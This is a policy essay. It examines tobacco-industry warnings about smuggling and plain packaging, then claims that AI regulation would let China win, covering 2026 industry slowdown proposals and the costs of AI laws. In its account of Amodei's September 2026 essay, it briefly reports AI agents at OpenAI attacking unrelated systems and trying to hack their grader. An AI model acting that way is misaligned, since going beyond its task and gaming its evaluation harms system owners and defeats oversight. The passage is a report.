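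The warning that high taxes would lead to smuggling came true, but partly because the manufacturers supplied the cigarettes. The warning was also a strategy to get taxes cut, and it succeeded. Contraband fell after the tax cut, but the political scientist Christian Leuprecht notes that the government introduced export taxes in the same year, so it's hard to say which did more. The medical review estimates that Canadians smoked 30–40 billion extra cigarettes over a decade because of the smuggling and the lower prices, and that this will eventually kill 30,000 to 40,000 of them. This rough calculation assumes about one death per million cigarettes.

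Smuggling returned in the 2000s, with counterfeits from China and cigarettes from small factories on reserves. So high taxes can attract smugglers without the big companies' help. But in the early 1990s the government could have dealt with much of the smuggling by keeping its tax on exports or by making manufacturers pay for any of their cigarettes that smugglers brought back. In *Progress in combating cigarette smuggling*, Joossens and Raw (2008) looked at Italy, Spain and Britain and concluded that the key was to control the supply chain, which was largely in the industry's hands.

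When a claimant controls the outcome it predicts, it is partly saying what it will choose to do, as when an AI company says a law will make it leave a market. A government can try to change that choice, with a penalty if necessary, before giving up the rule.

### The growers

Tobacco farmers made more sympathetic witnesses than cigarette companies. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, founded in 1984, argued that tobacco supported rural jobs and export income in poor countries and that farmers had no good alternative crop.

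Internal documents show that the manufacturers paid for much of this campaign. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Rothmans supplied most of the growers' association's money. According to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, an industry body called INFOTAB began working in 1988 to turn the association from a "largely ineffectual trade association" into a powerful lobby. In 1992 six manufacturers set up Agro-Tobacco Services to continue the work. Its only employee, Martin Oldman, gave the growers reports on the economics of tobacco farming and produced their newsletter, which went to governments and the press.

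The industry used this argument before it had the association. *‘Manage and mitigate punitive regulatory measures, enhance the corporate image’* describes a May 1983 presentation to officials of the UN's food agency and delegates from developing countries. The presentation stressed small farmers' jobs, export profits and tax revenue. It drew on what the industry called "two separate and independent studies", which also praised BAT's work with farmers.

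Farmers who depend on tobacco have reason to worry about people smoking less. But if a British law reduces smoking, manufacturers need less leaf from every country, so growers in Brazil don't gain the sales that growers in Malawi lose. Income moves from one country's farmers to another's mainly when manufacturers change where they buy.

American growers complained when cigarette companies bought more cheap foreign leaf, and in 1993 Congress required cigarettes made in the United States to contain at least 75% American tobacco. An international trade panel ruled against the law the next year, and the United States replaced it with import quotas. In Canada, an Ontario farmer interviewed for the Center for Public Integrity's *Canada's boom in smuggled cigarettes* was struggling with foreign competition that undercut his prices and a shrinking number of smokers.

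The growers' warning was partly true, because less smoking does mean less work for them, but that doesn't mean health rules shift their income to foreigners. The manufacturers' use of the warning was plainly strategic. It also left the farmers badly represented, since an association that relies on leaf buyers for its money can't easily complain about the prices they pay.

### Plain packaging

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain cigarette packs, with large health warnings and no logos. The industry said the packs would be easy to counterfeit and would increase illicit trade. KPMG, the accounting firm hired by the manufacturers to measure the black market, put the illicit share of Australian tobacco at 11.8% in 2012 and 13.9% in 2013. These figures don't show that the packs caused the rise. *Introduction of standardised packaging and availability of illicit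 cigarettes* reports that academic research and the Chantler review, which the British government commissioned, found no evidence that illicit trade had grown after the change, but that there was little independent evidence either way.

Britain was considering the same law. Official figures showed the black market shrinking from 10 billion cigarettes in 2005–06 to 3 billion in 2011. That year, just as the government announced a consultation on plain packs, newspapers began to report that the black market was growing, using data the tobacco companies had paid for. *Illicit tobacco trade is 'booming'*, a study of the newspaper coverage, found that independent data didn't support these stories. It also cites a review that found the methods behind industry-funded estimates opaque.

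The official figure was back up to 5.5 billion by 2016–17, so illicit trade did grow after 2011. But British manufacturers didn't have to use plain packs until May 2016, and shops had another year to sell the old ones, so plain packaging can hardly explain most of the increase.

Another study, *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, examined four companies' submissions to the British consultation. The companies cited 83 pieces of evidence. The researchers obtained 74 of them, and 63 of those dealt at least partly with illicit trade. Some of the sources were less independent than they looked. BAT quoted a warning from the Tobacco Retailers Alliance, which represents 26,000 shopkeepers, without disclosing that the alliance was funded by a trade association that BAT and two other manufacturers funded. Deloitte, a consultancy, had written two reports for a similar group in Australia,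 suggesting that plain packs would make customers wait longer at the till.

The forecast about packaging therefore looks false, on fairly limited evidence, and the timing of the press stories suggests that it was strategic.

The companies and the British government still disagree about the size of the black market. KPMG, working for Philip Morris International, estimated that 32.3% of the cigarettes smoked in Britain in 2025 were counterfeit or contraband (Asian Trader, 2026). Japan Tobacco's British business puts the figure at 42%. The official estimate for all tobacco in 2024–25 is 12%. Japan Tobacco's figure is higher partly because it covers all cigarettes without British duty, including those people bought legally on holiday, which KPMG put at 13% of the market. That still leaves a wide gap, and Australia's recent experience shows that the official figure may be wrong.

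### Australia's black market

In October 2025 the Australian tax office published an estimate of illicit tobacco and warned people not to rely on it. Tests of sewage for traces of tobacco had suggested that Australians were smoking far more than the office had thought. Later official estimates are much higher:

| Source | Period | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Taxation Office | 2023–24 | 25% of tobacco |
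| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner | 2024–25 | 50–60% of tobacco |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | 2024–25 | 69% of tobacco |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | 2025 | 80% of all nicotine, including vapes |

The first row comes from the Australian Taxation Office's *Latest estimates and findings for the tobacco tax gap* (2025) and the second from the Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner (2025), an official the government appointed to coordinate its response.

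The last two come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026). The Bureau used sewage from 60 treatment plants to estimate how much nicotine Australians consume, then subtracted what they bought legally. It found that since 2017 total consumption had risen by almost 40%, while the population grew by 14%, and that the illicit share had risen from 12% to 80%.

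A government survey seems to contradict them. It found that 5.6% of Australians aged 14 and over smoked every day in 2025, the lowest rate on record, according to Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026). People may be hiding their smoking from interviewers, or the remaining smokers and vapers may be using more. But the black market has almost certainly become very large. The same survey found that 34% of smokers had recently used illicit tobacco, up from 10% in 2019. Legal imports more than halved in two years. The government collected A$7.7 billion in tobacco tax in 2024–25 and expected only A$4.1 billion the following year, according to AAP's *Up in smoke*.

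Plain packaging is the least likely cause of the rise in illicit tobacco. Australia had required plain packs for about five years when the illicit share was still 12%, and Britain requires them too. The Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner lists about ten causes, including the price gap, easy access and weak penalties, but not packaging.

Tax is a much better explanation. The price of legal tobacco has almost tripled since the end of 2016. The statisticians think illicit prices have barely changed, though they inferred this from import prices because nobody records what illegal sellers charge. Excise, the tax on tobacco, made up A$30.57 of the A$42.99 price of a typical pack of 20, according to Clearing the Air's *Australian Senate committee calls for wider legal vape sales* (2026). A smuggler who avoids the tax can charge half the legal price and still make a good profit. *Taxation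 of tobacco, alcohol, and sugar-sweetened beverages*, a review of international evidence, concluded that price differences are not a significant factor in illicit trade, but that's hard to believe of Australia.

Weak enforcement also matters, and Queensland is a good test because the excise is the same in every state. Its officials can close a shop for three months for selling illegal tobacco, and landlords who ignore the sales face penalties. Queensland had 159 officers for this work by October 2025, whereas Victoria began enforcement only in February 2026, with 14, according to Economics for Health's *Queensland is Leading Australia’s Fight Against Illicit Tobacco* (2026). After Queensland brought in tougher laws in November 2025, legal cigarette sales there rose by 55% in the first month and stayed at least 40% above their previous level for the next six months, according to The Queenslander's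 *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026), while national sales barely changed.

The figures come from major retailers, which probably also gained customers who used to buy legal cigarettes in the shops that closed. Even taken at face value, the increase would leave a large black market. If legal sellers in Queensland had 31% of the market, as the national estimate implies, a 55% increase would take them to 48%:

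31% × 1.55 ≈ 48%

The comparison also can't show that tax doesn't matter, because the tax didn't differ between the states. The most likely explanation is that high taxes made smuggling very profitable and weak enforcement let sellers collect the profit. Britain's tax per cigarette is a little over half of Australia's. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) reports that the official estimate of Britain's illicit share fell from 16.9% to 12% over two decades of rising taxes and stronger enforcement. If the industry's estimates are right, though, Britain is a much weaker example.

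Australians can buy vapes legally only from pharmacies and only in three flavours. The Commissioner estimates that 95.7% of vapes sold in Australia are illegal, and she doesn't think price is the reason.

Australia's opposition wants to cut the tobacco excise by 80%, which would lower the average price of a pack to roughly A$16–26. The assistant customs minister, Julian Hill, replies that illegal cigarettes would be cheaper even with no excise. That may be true, but fewer smokers would break the law to save a few dollars than to save A$20. A cut that large would also make smoking cheaper for everyone, including teenagers, which was the main harm from Canada's 1994 tax cut.

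The industry's warning that high taxes would feed a black market has largely come true in Australia. The companies also have an interest in giving it, since they would sell more cigarettes if the tax fell. But they don't appear to control the outcome this time. The Commissioner describes a trade run by organised crime, and the companies' own legal sales have collapsed. Anyone who stopped listening to them about illicit trade after the false alarm over plain packs would have missed a warning that was largely correct.

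## Who says AI regulation will let China win, and what they ask for

American technology companies, investors and officials have warned since about 2017 that China could overtake the United States in AI. Some wanted public money, some wanted fewer rules, and some wanted new rules to hold China back. In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies called for their industry to slow down, and President Trump cited China as a reason not to.

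### How the argument grew

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. He wanted a national AI strategy with more money for research.

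Schmidt later chaired a government commission on AI and national security, whose members included other technology executives. In March 2020 the commission recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure, according to Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Researchers would have needed to rent a lot of computing power, so cloud companies such as Google stood to gain some of the money.

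The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their paper, explains that people who think they are in a race may start to treat ethical considerations as obstacles and drop them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written two longer studies. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the idea of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage adding that many people promoting the idea stand to gain from investment or looser rules. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he and three co-authors trace how technology companies brought the argument to Washington. One co-author summarises the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold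 Washington an AI race*.

The argument has also led to more regulation. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises technology companies on China, writes that in 2021 and 2022 American officials at first worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but came to worry about China in particular. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which cost American chip companies sales.

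### From "license us" to "don't slow us down"

In 2023 and 2024 a Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI. Leach analysed the testimony of the 21 witnesses and found a theme she calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. William Dally of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, told senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". The head of a small company that detects fake videos warned them not to copy China's state-driven approach.

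Leach is a harsh critic of the industry, but the examples she chose are fairly mild. None of the executives she quotes said that a particular safety rule would let China win. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, even asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, made the argument more bluntly in a June 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

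The claim became much more common in early 2025. In January Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI war". A few days later Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the release of DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). In its March submission to the White House, OpenAI asked it to override state AI laws. Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also sent submissions, and Abiri quotes their references to global competition or China.

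On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". According to Lawfare, he had announced it by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with rules. Altman testified again and still accepted some federal rules, but he said it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, which was nearly the opposite of what he had proposed two years earlier.

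The same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of state rules would help China. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban in the New York Times, and many Republican governors opposed it too. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The vote shows that an appeal to China can achieve little when a proposal also takes power away from the states. In December 2025 Trump turned to the courts, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

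### The industry asks to slow down

In a January 2026 essay, summarised by Semafor, Dario Amodei was still using China as an argument against slowing down. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. He wrote that democracies had to outpace autocracies, and called for chip controls and for laws requiring AI companies to be more open.

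He changed his mind within months. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

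He also wrote that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. By 2026, he wrote, researchers could use the time to study models that actually deceive and cheat.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
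2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed too. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), an otherwise hostile piece, credits the essay with getting these three and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to talk to each other.

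In July, before Amodei's essay, 1,134 people working at AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Trump answered on 13 September in Ireland, saying that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that wouldn't happen. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable,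 but also to stay ahead of China. Commentators joined in, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

#### What this does to the idea of China as a shield

In September 2026, politicians were using the China argument to defend AI companies against regulation, while the heads of three of the main companies were asking for restraint. Johnson was defending the companies' right to regulate themselves just after Amodei had asked governments to make his competitors accept outside evaluators. Before then, it had been easy to see the argument as one that companies used to protect themselves.

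That makes it hard to believe that the whole industry invokes China only to avoid rules. But Amodei still argued from competition with China. He wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies have over Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead and could come to dominate democracies militarily. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China chips and chipmaking equipment.

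The two requests fit together. If American companies are nine months ahead, Amodei's rule lets them spend up to nine months of that lead on safety. If chip controls stretch the lead to fifteen months, they can spend up to fifteen. But he also wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is shorter than that, his rule forbids the slowdown he thinks would help, unless controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too.

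Amodei therefore no longer treats China as a reason to reject a slowdown, but he still treats it as a limit on how long one can last. Anyone who wants a shorter slowdown only has to argue that the lead over China is small.

Other parts of the industry changed less. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

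### From the accord to December

On 29 September Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

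The six companies agreed to audits without waiting for Chinese companies to accept the same ones. They presumably don't expect to lose their lead because of an audit, which matters if any of them later says that a legally required audit would have that effect. They may also have agreed because a voluntary promise is easier to back out of than a law.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that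 the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The draft is awkward for a company that opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, though it isn't a complete reversal. Amodei had objected to a ban with nothing in its place, and wrote in 2025 that a federal standard on openness could replace state laws. But a government that must prove imminent catastrophe in court could hardly enforce the gradual slowdown he had called for a month earlier.

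Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), went further than the draft. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of the most advanced AI. He listed steps Anthropic was already taking towards them. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He also noted that OpenAI wanted to pace.

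Trump's tone softened more than his policy did. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

### Do they say the same thing to everyone?

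In Beijing, Lee Raymond of Exxon made one prediction about China's exports, while his industry's consultant predicted the opposite in Washington. Nvidia and Anthropic are worth comparing in the same way because both argue from American leadership, but Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and Anthropic wants the government to stop the sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct and got the job back less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). He argues that American leadership depends on the world's developers using American technology. He says that if Washington bars Nvidia from China, Chinese developers will write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will grow strong enough at home to compete everywhere else. He told investors much the same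 in May 2025, when he complained that a $50 billion market was closed to American industry. At a trade fair in Beijing two months later, he praised Chinese AI models as world class. This flattered customers, but it was also consistent with his message in Washington that China already had capable AI developers and that they should be using Nvidia's chips.

His forecasts of who will win have been less consistent. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", blaming cheaper Chinese energy and the prospect of fifty sets of American state rules. Within hours he said in an Nvidia statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win. Because he changed his prediction so quickly, it is better read as a complaint about regulation than as a forecast.

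Huang has also changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips, and the company accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about it. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He may have learned something new, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. But his earlier denial helped Nvidia, because controls look more necessary if smugglers are already getting around them.

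Anthropic has consistently supported controls on chips. Amodei has argued for them in his essays and in Anthropic's submission to the White House, and he discussed American leadership in AI at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The company has few Chinese customers who might object. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which it said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

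Anthropic's pitch to investors is also in tension with its call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when the company made that call, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Someone can believe both that AI will eventually be worth that much and that it should arrive a year or two later. But investors usually want growth, so if growth conflicts with a delay, shareholders will press for growth.

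OpenAI is harder to judge because Altman's position changed over time rather than between audiences. He asked for licences in 2023, warned against government approval in 2025 and backed a slowdown in 2026. He could defend each change, since DeepSeek had made the US lead look smaller by 2025 and OpenAI's own agents had misbehaved by 2026. But his position also matched what Washington wanted to hear in 2023, when senators were worried about AI, and in 2025, when the new administration wanted dominance. His September 2026 statement is the most credible of the three because it didn't match what Washington wanted to hear.

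### Would they accept a rule that binds their rivals?

Nvidia doesn't do especially well on this test, though the test is hard to apply to export controls. Washington can stop Nvidia and its American competitor AMD from selling chips in China, but it can't stop Huawei. It can make chips harder for Huawei to manufacture by restricting the equipment its suppliers need. A company worried mainly about Huawei should welcome those restrictions, as Amodei does, but Nvidia has put its effort into getting permission to sell. It got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump allowed sales of the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

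Anthropic asked the government to make its competitors accept the outside evaluators it had accepted for itself. It also proposed a domestic law without waiting for a treaty, a step DuPont had resisted on CFCs. The leaked bill counts against Anthropic, because the text a company sends to Congress is better evidence of what it will accept than an essay is.

Anthropic's support for an agreement with China counts for less. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls" meant to preserve the American lead. If Salib is right, a deal on those terms won't happen, and a company gives up nothing by favouring it. Amodei did warn that parts of his plan might be much harder to achieve than others.

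Anthropic had also been subject to a rule that didn't bind its Chinese rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that such measures might help China. Amodei asked for a slowdown less than three months after the withdrawal ended, so he knew how government restrictions can harm a company.

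### Who gains from the remedy?

The companies and investors who warn about China disagree about what to do, and each has asked for something that would help its own business:

| Who | Request | How it would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No safety rules that slow companies down | His firm invests in AI start-ups |
| Wang, 2025 | More public spending on data and computing | Scale AI sold data services to the government |
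| OpenAI, 2025 | A federal override of state AI laws, and the right to train on copyrighted works | Fewer rules and cheaper data |
| Nvidia, since 2025 | Permission to sell more advanced chips to China | More sales |
| Anthropic, since 2025 | Tighter controls on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, that companies have also used the race to call for more power for their data centres.

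Nvidia has the most obvious interest. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market "massively lucrative" and compares its hold on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the power of Tolkien's ring. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that the same pressure existed across the industry, because technology companies had earned what they could from a protected lead and now wanted to sell American chips and models around the world.

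Anthropic also stands to gain, though less obviously. Chip controls hurt Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, and the crackdown Amodei wants on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) would hurt them too. Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a security threat. It can be both, because a Chinese company that copies a model cheaply takes customers from Anthropic and narrows the US lead.

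A slowdown could help Anthropic too. Karpf observed that the company was in the lead when it asked everyone to slow down, and a leader has little to lose if its competitors slow down as well. Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Antitrust law normally stops rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, since that would save them money at their customers' expense. A waiver therefore needs strict limits, whatever the motives of the companies asking for it.

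Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, was more cynical, telling the state newspaper Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The newspaper has reasons to present American safety concerns as an attack on China. Self-interest also doesn't explain the employees' letter very well, because people who own shares in a fast-growing company would normally want that growth to continue.

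Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing interests in the dispute over chips, so their interests alone can't settle which company is right. But because both have a stake, neither company's confidence should count for much.

### People with no AI to sell

Many people who hold this view don't earn money from AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Vice President JD Vance worried in 2025 that if America paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see danger even in China's diplomacy on AI rules at the United Nations.

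Biden's officials seem to have been sincere, because they were blunter in private than in public. Two Axios journalists wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with the president's senior staff came back to the subject of China. In 1971, by contrast, carmakers privately told the White House that they could accept a deadline they planned to attack in public.

Sincere officials may still have got the idea from companies. *When the Chips Are Down* makes roughly this argument, and Schmidt's commission is a good example of how it could happen. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on the state. Its review of the academic and policy literature found that officials and policy commentators largely drove the talk of a cold war, because they saw that AI had military as well as civilian uses.

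Both accounts are probably right about different people. Soldiers and diplomats knew that China was a rival without hearing it from Google's former chairman, but they needed help to understand how fast AI was improving, and the people who knew mostly worked for companies that wanted something. The fact that soldiers and diplomats share the fear of China is good evidence that it is more than a lobbying tactic. It is weaker evidence about how long the American lead is or how much a safety rule would shorten it, because officials have had to rely heavily on the companies to estimate both.

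## Does the evidence support the claim about AI and China?

Officials have a good deal of evidence for checking what AI companies tell them. California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026, several people outside the companies have estimated what such laws cost, and China publishes its own AI rules. The evidence is much better on some of the claim's five links than on others.

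### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *California’s SB 53*, a guide from the technology policy think tank FPF, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. It must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

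Developers don't need anyone's permission to train or release a model. A tougher bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have an independent audit every year. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

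New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), large developers must also help pay for the office that oversees them and send it regular summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. They have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

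The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They may have to notify the European Commission before training ends, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, but they don't have to wait for approval.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, shows how similar these laws are:

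| Law | Applies from | Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days | In the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2027 | 15 days | Required |

CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. That helps keep costs down, because a rule adds no cost for things a company would have done anyway.

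### What they cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft of the rules, which was not the final law, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. For the largest model it considered, this was about €1.4 million out of €2 billion. It assumed that a company would need five extra staff for about five months, an outside evaluation, and some paperwork. Five people may be too few, and the group wanted strict rules, so it had a reason to estimate a low cost.

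The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar calculation for the American laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that the required testing might cost a company $25 million a year, while training a next-generation model might cost $25–75 billion. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the cost closer to 1% of training. He added another 1% for the rules that safety campaigners wanted next, such as outside audits. With that 2% total, American companies that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times as large.

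Alexander also estimated that a tenfold lead in computing power is worth one to two years. On that basis, the time lost to a 2% cost is tiny:

log(1.02) ÷ log(10) ≈ 0.9%, and 0.9% of one to two years ≈ three to six days

These are guesses, and official forecasts can be far too low, as the one for Sarbanes-Oxley was. But even if the cost were ten times as high, the same formula gives a loss of one to two months. The obvious way to check would be to look at what companies actually spent on SB 53 in its first year, but nobody seems to have published that. This kind of law also has support from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, whose *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

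#### The €31 billion forecast

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe a much larger sum, €31 billion over five years, and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* describes as "a high-profile US lobbyist".

Much of the dispute was about which costs to count. The draft required companies to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Mueller included this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called that misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. The Commission's approach is right for those companies but wrong for a start-up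 that doesn't have one.

The total also depends on how many AI systems count as "high-risk", since the strictest rules apply only to those systems. If compliance adds 20% to the cost of a high-risk system and one system in ten is high-risk, it adds 2% to the cost of AI overall. Mueller himself said the debate depended on this fraction. The think tank CEPS (2021), whose study for the Commission had supplied the underlying numbers, published a response after the forecast made headlines.

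Whether or not the €31 billion forecast was right, it isn't evidence about the cost of making a powerful model safer. It was based on the 2021 draft, which regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared.

Rules on how businesses use AI may well be the more expensive kind. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) warned that such costs could run into billions of dollars across the American economy. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE reports that several companies have dropped AI projects because of regulation. Alexander shares the worry. He thinks China's best chance is to put slightly weaker models to work faster in factories and drones, so a law that makes thousands of small businesses nervous about using AI could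 matter more than one that makes Google write a report. A warning about China may therefore be reasonable for the first kind of law but not the second.

#### Licences and pauses

A licence or a pause would set a company back far more than a disclosure rule, because it directly delays the release of models. If a government needs three months to approve each model, the company's customers wait three months, however little the paperwork costs. That delay would equal an eighth to a quarter of a lead of one to two years.

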